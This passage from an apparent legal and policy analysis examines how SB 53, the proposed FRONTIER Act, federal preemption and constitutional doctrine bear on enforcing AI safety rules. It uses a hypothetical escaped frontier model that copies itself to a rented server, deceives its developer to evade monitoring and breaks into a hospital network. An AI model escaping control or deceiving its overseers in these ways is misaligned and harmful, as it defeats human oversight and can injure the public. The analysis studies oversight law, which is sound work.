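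The size of California's legal office is a better answer, at least for lawsuits. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta, and the state could assign more. Most of the leading developers are based in California, so Bullock's point about out-of-state companies applies less there. But lawyers who can prove that a company broke a promise may not be able to design a better containment system, and a judge who orders OpenAI to fix its test environments will need someone to check the work.

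States that cooperate can split the cost of experts, but SB 53 makes it harder for them to share evidence. California can pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and appropriate state agencies, and to the federal government. That list does not clearly include other states' attorneys general.

Bullock seems right about Illinois and somewhat too pessimistic about California and New York. The Maine lender's case shows that a state can examine an out-of-state company when it can withhold a license and send trained examiners. Neither California nor Illinois can do both for AI.

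### Complying with a thin document

Even a well-staffed office can enforce only what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures," according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A brief, general framework can therefore be enough to comply.

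A vague framework is also safer for the company. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be penalized for breaking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. In February 2026 it objected to the release of a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September it said OpenAI had not published risk assessments that the company had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could not have made this second accusation against a lab that had never made the commitment.

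Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case largely supports this. AEI nevertheless considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defense of the framework requirement, but it doesn't justify defining loss of control so narrowly that most cases are excluded.

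In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards, although it had opposed the original bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Newsom went further on November 18 with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout development and expand incident reporting. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The new recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

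Standards like these would affect people far outside California. Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that labs cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state, so a change made for one state reaches everyone. His argument is much stronger against a limit on training than against a duty to report a model's escape, because reporting doesn't require changing the model.

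### The escaped model under SB 53

Suppose the California developer's model escapes on March 1, 2027, and the developer discovers the escape that day. If the escape is a critical safety incident, the developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by March 16. If the escape poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

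Whether the developer has to report at all depends on what the model did.

| What happened | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The model copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody | Probably not |
| It deceived the developer to get around monitoring during ordinary internal use | Yes, if this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| It deceived the developer in a test designed to provoke deception | Not on that ground |
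| It broke into a hospital's network and a patient died as a result | Yes |

In the first case, the developer could stay silent without breaking SB 53's reporting rule. The FRONTIER Act would require a report in all four cases if the developer had lost control of the model.

If the escape was reportable and the developer is large, Bonta's office could seek up to $1 million for the missing report. SB 53 has no provision making each day a new violation, so waiting until June would not clearly cost the company more than waiting until March 17. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum would reach $100 million by June 12. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but SB 53's penalties apply only to large ones, so the attorney general would have to try the Unfair Competition Law instead.

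An employee could send a tip directly to California's Office of Emergency Services, which could share it with the state's attorney general and with federal officials. California has chosen to allow this sharing, which avoids the constitutional question of whether Congress could make the office forward the tip. The attorney general could then subpoena the company's records before deciding whether to sue.

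New York and Illinois would probably add little. New York's deadline would be March 4, but its definition also requires death or bodily injury for a loss of control to count, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A model used only inside a California lab may also have too little connection to either state for that state's law to apply.

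If the escaped copy were still running, California could ask a judge to order the developer to help find it and shut it down. The state would have a good nuisance argument if the copy were attacking computers in California. If it were running on a server in Nevada without attacking anything, the argument would be much weaker, and a California court might have no power over the server's owner.

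## How federal law and the courts can block state enforcement

California could no longer sue developers under SB 53 if Congress overrode the law or a company persuaded a court to strike it down. President Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Congress is the main threat to the duty to report an escape, because the constitutional arguments companies have used against other AI laws don't apply well to a reporting rule.

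### What each preemption proposal would displace

The broadest proposal was the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025. The House had passed a version that would have barred states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," as quoted in *Moratoria After Murphy* by the Yale law student Jared Riggs. It exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it covered most other AI rules, including safety frameworks, and put no federal duties in their place. The moratorium failed after members of both parties and state attorneys general opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

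For three years, the June 2026 discussion draft would have displaced laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Some commentators thought this covered only the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws. Bullock expects that courts would read it more broadly, because the draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and safety testing before release.

Bullock's best precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, but a California law told slaughterhouses how to treat pigs that could not walk and banned them from selling meat from those pigs. California defended the ban as a rule about sales, but the Supreme Court held that it worked as a command to slaughterhouses about how to operate. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the June draft by regulating the sale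 of a chatbot if the only way to comply was to train the model differently.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Rep. Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes it as a ban on "new substantive obligations" for developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. States would keep authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. The sponsors plainly mean to displace the three frontier laws, though a state might argue that a law already in force is not "new." The advocacy group ARI worries that loose drafting could extend the clause to laws about AI's effects on patients and consumers.

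The SAFE AI Act would set minimum standards that states could exceed. The revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan outlined in November appears to move in that direction too. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described Congress at the end of that month as considering minimum standards.

The table gives the likely effect on existing laws. The moratorium column shows what would have happened if Congress had enacted it.

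| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | A federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Stronger rules stay |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Blocked | Blocked | Probably stays | Stays |
| Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Blocked | Almost certainly blocked | Probably stays | Stays |
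| Idaho's child safety rules for chatbots | Blocked | Uncertain | Stays | Stays |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Stays | Stays | Mostly stays | Stays |

The entry for training data under the June draft matches what Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

"Mostly" in the last row matters for cases like California's suit against OpenAI. The state could still argue that a company deceived its customers about containment, but it could no longer use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice. A developer would also argue that a nuisance order to improve its containment was in effect a new obligation. That argument has some support in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked an injured patient's negligence suit.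 If the sponsors want lawsuits like California's to continue, they should name nuisance and negligence claims in the bill's list of preserved state powers.

A federal floor would mainly protect California's freedom to adopt the stricter standards that Governor Newsom proposed in November. It would do less for SB 53, because the FRONTIER Act is already stricter than SB 53 on reporting a loss of control.

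Anthropic's experience suggests that it has become harder to win support for preempting SB 53. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill the company circulated that month, which would have displaced the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is now. Anthropic then said it would change the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. They also won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Those attorneys general have an obvious interest in keeping their power to sue, though a bill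 would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Preemption without federal rules

Many opponents of the 2025 moratorium said it was not only unwise but unconstitutional. Their argument relied on *Murphy v. NCAA*, the sports betting case, and has four parts:

1. Congress may not order a state not to regulate.
2. Congress may displace state law only through a federal law that regulates private actors.
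3. The moratorium placed no duty on any AI company.
4. The moratorium was therefore an order to the states, and Congress had no power to give it.

Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, accept a strong form of the second premise. They read the Supreme Court as requiring a federal scheme that regulates the conduct of the companies involved. Past practice supports their reading. When Congress overrode Vermont's labels for genetically modified food in 2016, for example, it replaced them with a weaker federal label.

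Riggs thinks they misread *Murphy*. The Court said there that a law also counts as regulating private actors if it gives them a right. Its example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which is worded as an order to states not to regulate fares and routes. The Court read it as giving airlines a right to set fares and choose routes, subject only to federal limits. On this view, the moratorium gave AI companies a right to be free of certain state laws, and Congress can create a right without also writing a code of conduct. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts but did not regulate how they made them.

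Riggs also argues that whether a preemption clause commandeers states should not depend on whether the statute also contains a federal regulatory scheme. A law that gives orders to state officials is invalid even when Congress heavily regulates the same industry, as it did with guns when the Court decided *Printz*.

A harder objection concerns a moratorium on new laws only. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then freezes state AI laws, and Montana passes the same ban a month later. Students could use AI in Montana but not in California, so it is hard to say what federal right everyone has. Riggs answers that the right is to be free of AI laws passed after a certain date. Constitutional rights sometimes work this way. Under the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Employment Division v. Smith*, religious believers generally have to obey ordinary laws but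 have a right not to be singled out by special ones. (The House's 2025 text did not raise this problem, because it barred enforcement of old and new laws alike.)

Riggs has the better legal argument. His theory would not let Congress get around *Murphy* by calling any order to a state a private right, because the sports betting law required states to keep restrictions on people and gave nobody any freedom. He also has a close precedent that he does not mention, since Congress has barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 and has not imposed a federal tax in its place. But the airline law left airlines under extensive federal regulation, and a judge who thought that mattered could quote the Court's phrase about "federal" constraints. Riggs suggests reducing this risk by writing the law as a grant of immunity to private parties.

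The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this dispute because it gives developers federal duties. Riggs thinks broad preemption with no federal standard would be constitutional but a bad idea.

### State rules for models trained elsewhere

Even if Congress does nothing, a developer can challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or unduly burdening it.

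Discrimination is the easier claim to win. If Illinois required developers to hire auditors with offices in the state, a court would almost certainly strike that down. The three frontier laws classify developers by computing power and revenue instead of location, so a company gains nothing by moving its headquarters.

Courts can strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. The grower already had access to a packing plant 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new one in Arizona. The Court ruled for the grower.

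The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law in effect regulates how farmers in states like Iowa house their sows. The producers said they could not easily separate California's pork from everyone else's and would have to change how they raised pigs nationwide. Kevin Frazier similarly argues that AI labs cannot train a separate model for each state.

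The producers lost 5–4. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling business elsewhere, but they disagreed about the *Pike* test. Three justices in the majority thought judges could not weigh money against a moral interest in how farmers treat pigs. Six justices, drawn from both sides, thought courts could, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because no majority accepted both points. A developer with good evidence of its costs might therefore do better, although preventing deaths is a much weightier local benefit than preventing cruelty to pigs in another state.

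Suppose New York banned the sale of any model not trained on an isolated network. A California lab that wanted New York customers would have to change how it trained its only frontier model, and people in all 50 states would use the result. After *Ross*, that effect alone would not invalidate the law. The lab could try to show under *Pike* that isolation added months to training and did little for safety.

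The lab would have a stronger case if it sold nothing in New York and the state applied its rule to it anyway. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let the state block takeover offers even when none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. The *Ross* majority distinguished that kind of direct control over out-of-state transactions from a rule about local sales.

The other is a real conflict between states. Illinois once required trucks to use curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a trucker crossing both states would have had to stop and change them. The Court struck down the Illinois rule in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). If New York required developers to keep complete logs of users' conversations and Illinois required them to delete the same logs, a company could make a similar argument. The current frontier laws have different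 deadlines, but a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest.

None of this would much help the developer whose model escaped, because the company, its engineers and its records are in California, and the state is asking only for a report. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by authorizing state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, as it did for state insurance regulation in 1945. A federal floor should expressly authorize stricter state rules, so that developers could not use *Pike* to challenge them.

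### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order called for an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department set up the task force by memo in January 2026. It is instructed to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal rules preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.

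According to S&P Global, the order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026, and to restrict access to billions of dollars in broadband funding for states that keep them. A state that lost money could argue that Congress set the broadband program's terms in 2021 and did not mention AI laws. That argument is strong because states must be able to see a condition before they accept federal money. But a state that wants to finish a rural network may still decide not to spend two years in court.

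The order cannot displace state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. When President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican citizens on death row, Texas refused. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the president could not turn a treaty obligation into binding domestic law without Congress. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only if a statute gives the agency that authority. No statute now gives any agency authority over the safety of frontier models, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless a judge rules otherwise.

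### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

The Justice Department has taken the side of Elon Musk's company xAI in at least two lawsuits against state AI laws.

| | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Required safeguards against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Bans tools that make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people |
| Federal role | Moved to join the suit in April 2026 | Filed a statement supporting xAI in August 2026 |
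| Main federal argument | The law violates equal protection | The law is broader than federal law and could harm national security |
| What happened | The state agreed to pause enforcement, and the legislature replaced the law | An appeals court put the law on hold on October 2, 2026 |

In the Colorado case, the Justice Department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how AI affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted a department official accusing Colorado of forcing "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies. Within days, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request to block the law. But the state had joined in asking for the delay because its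 legislature might change the law first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a milder one. It is unclear how much the Justice Department influenced that decision, since the state's governor had wanted changes since at least 2025. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration's July proposal against state AI laws still singled out the old law, although Colorado had already repealed it.

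In Minnesota, the federal government filed a brief but did not become a party. It objected that the state's definition of an intimate image could cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The trial judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the company's free speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A month later, the federal appeals court in St. Louis stopped enforcement while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order is a setback for Minnesota, but it is temporary and is not a final ruling that the law is invalid.

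Neither case concerns a frontier safety law, and the arguments do not apply well to one. SB 53 does not tell developers how to treat different groups of people, so there is no basis for the equal protection claim. The task force's commerce argument would be hard to reconcile with *Ross*, and its preemption argument depends on a federal rule that does not yet exist.

Free speech is the most plausible ground for a challenge, at least to the duty to publish a safety framework. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A safety framework is less political, but a developer could argue that the state was forcing it to discuss a controversial subject. Requiring a confidential report that a model escaped on a certain day is much easier to defend, because the report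 states a fact and goes only to the government. If a court struck down the framework duty, California should still be able to enforce the reporting duty, since the two work independently.

The Justice Department, which is challenging state laws, would also be the main enforcer of the FRONTIER Act. In November it created another task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The task force could bring useful expertise, but it does not guarantee that the department would sue a developer for failing to file a report.

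### Before the federal office is ready

Preemption takes effect much faster than a government can hire people. ARI points out that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws immediately, while the private auditing system would take years to set up. ARI has reason to stress this problem because it wants stronger regulation, but the dates in the bill support its claim.

If the July text became law on March 1, 2027, the states' frontier reporting duties would stop applying that day, and Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, would never start. Most of the new Under Secretary's rules would be due by August 28, 2027. Even if the Under Secretary licensed the first independent verification organization on August 28, which is very optimistic, the largest developers would not have to hire one until August 2028.

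If the California developer's model escaped in April 2027, the company might still have a federal duty to report it, but to an official with no dedicated budget and perhaps no staff. California's attorney general might be unable to sue under the federal law because the Under Secretary would not yet have issued the regulations for opting in. The state could instead sue under its Unfair Competition Law, but that law works best when a company has broken a public promise. An employee could report the escape to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office might no longer have a rule to apply.

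Something similar happened in banking in 2004, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency declared that national banks did not have to follow many state laws against predatory mortgages. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis later concluded that federal bank regulators had prevented states from curbing abuses. Many of the worst lenders were not national banks, so preemption was only part of the problem. But states had rules and people ready to enforce them, and the federal government displaced those rules without policing predatory lending itself.

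Congress has timed preemption better before. When it created national nutrition labels in 1990, it delayed preemption of some state labeling rules until the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed whether federal rules were adequate. It also let states enforce the new federal standards in court. An AI law could do the same for each duty. State reporting rules would end when the federal office could receive and investigate reports, and state audit rules would end when enough federally licensed auditors were available. An official outside the Commerce Department, such as the head of the Government Accountability Office, could assess whether the office was ready, because the department would have an interest in finding it ready. An executive official would have to publish that assessment, respond to it, and make the final decision, so that an official who works for Congress would not have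 the power to end state rules.

Developers will have broken state rules before preemption's starting date, and Congress should let states finish those cases. The law should also cover the possibility that the federal office stops working after that date, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nearly did in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's preemption would continue even if the Under Secretary's office had no employees. An expiration date, which the June draft had and the July bill lacks, would at least force Congress to consider whether anyone was enforcing the federal rules before it renewed the ban on state ones.
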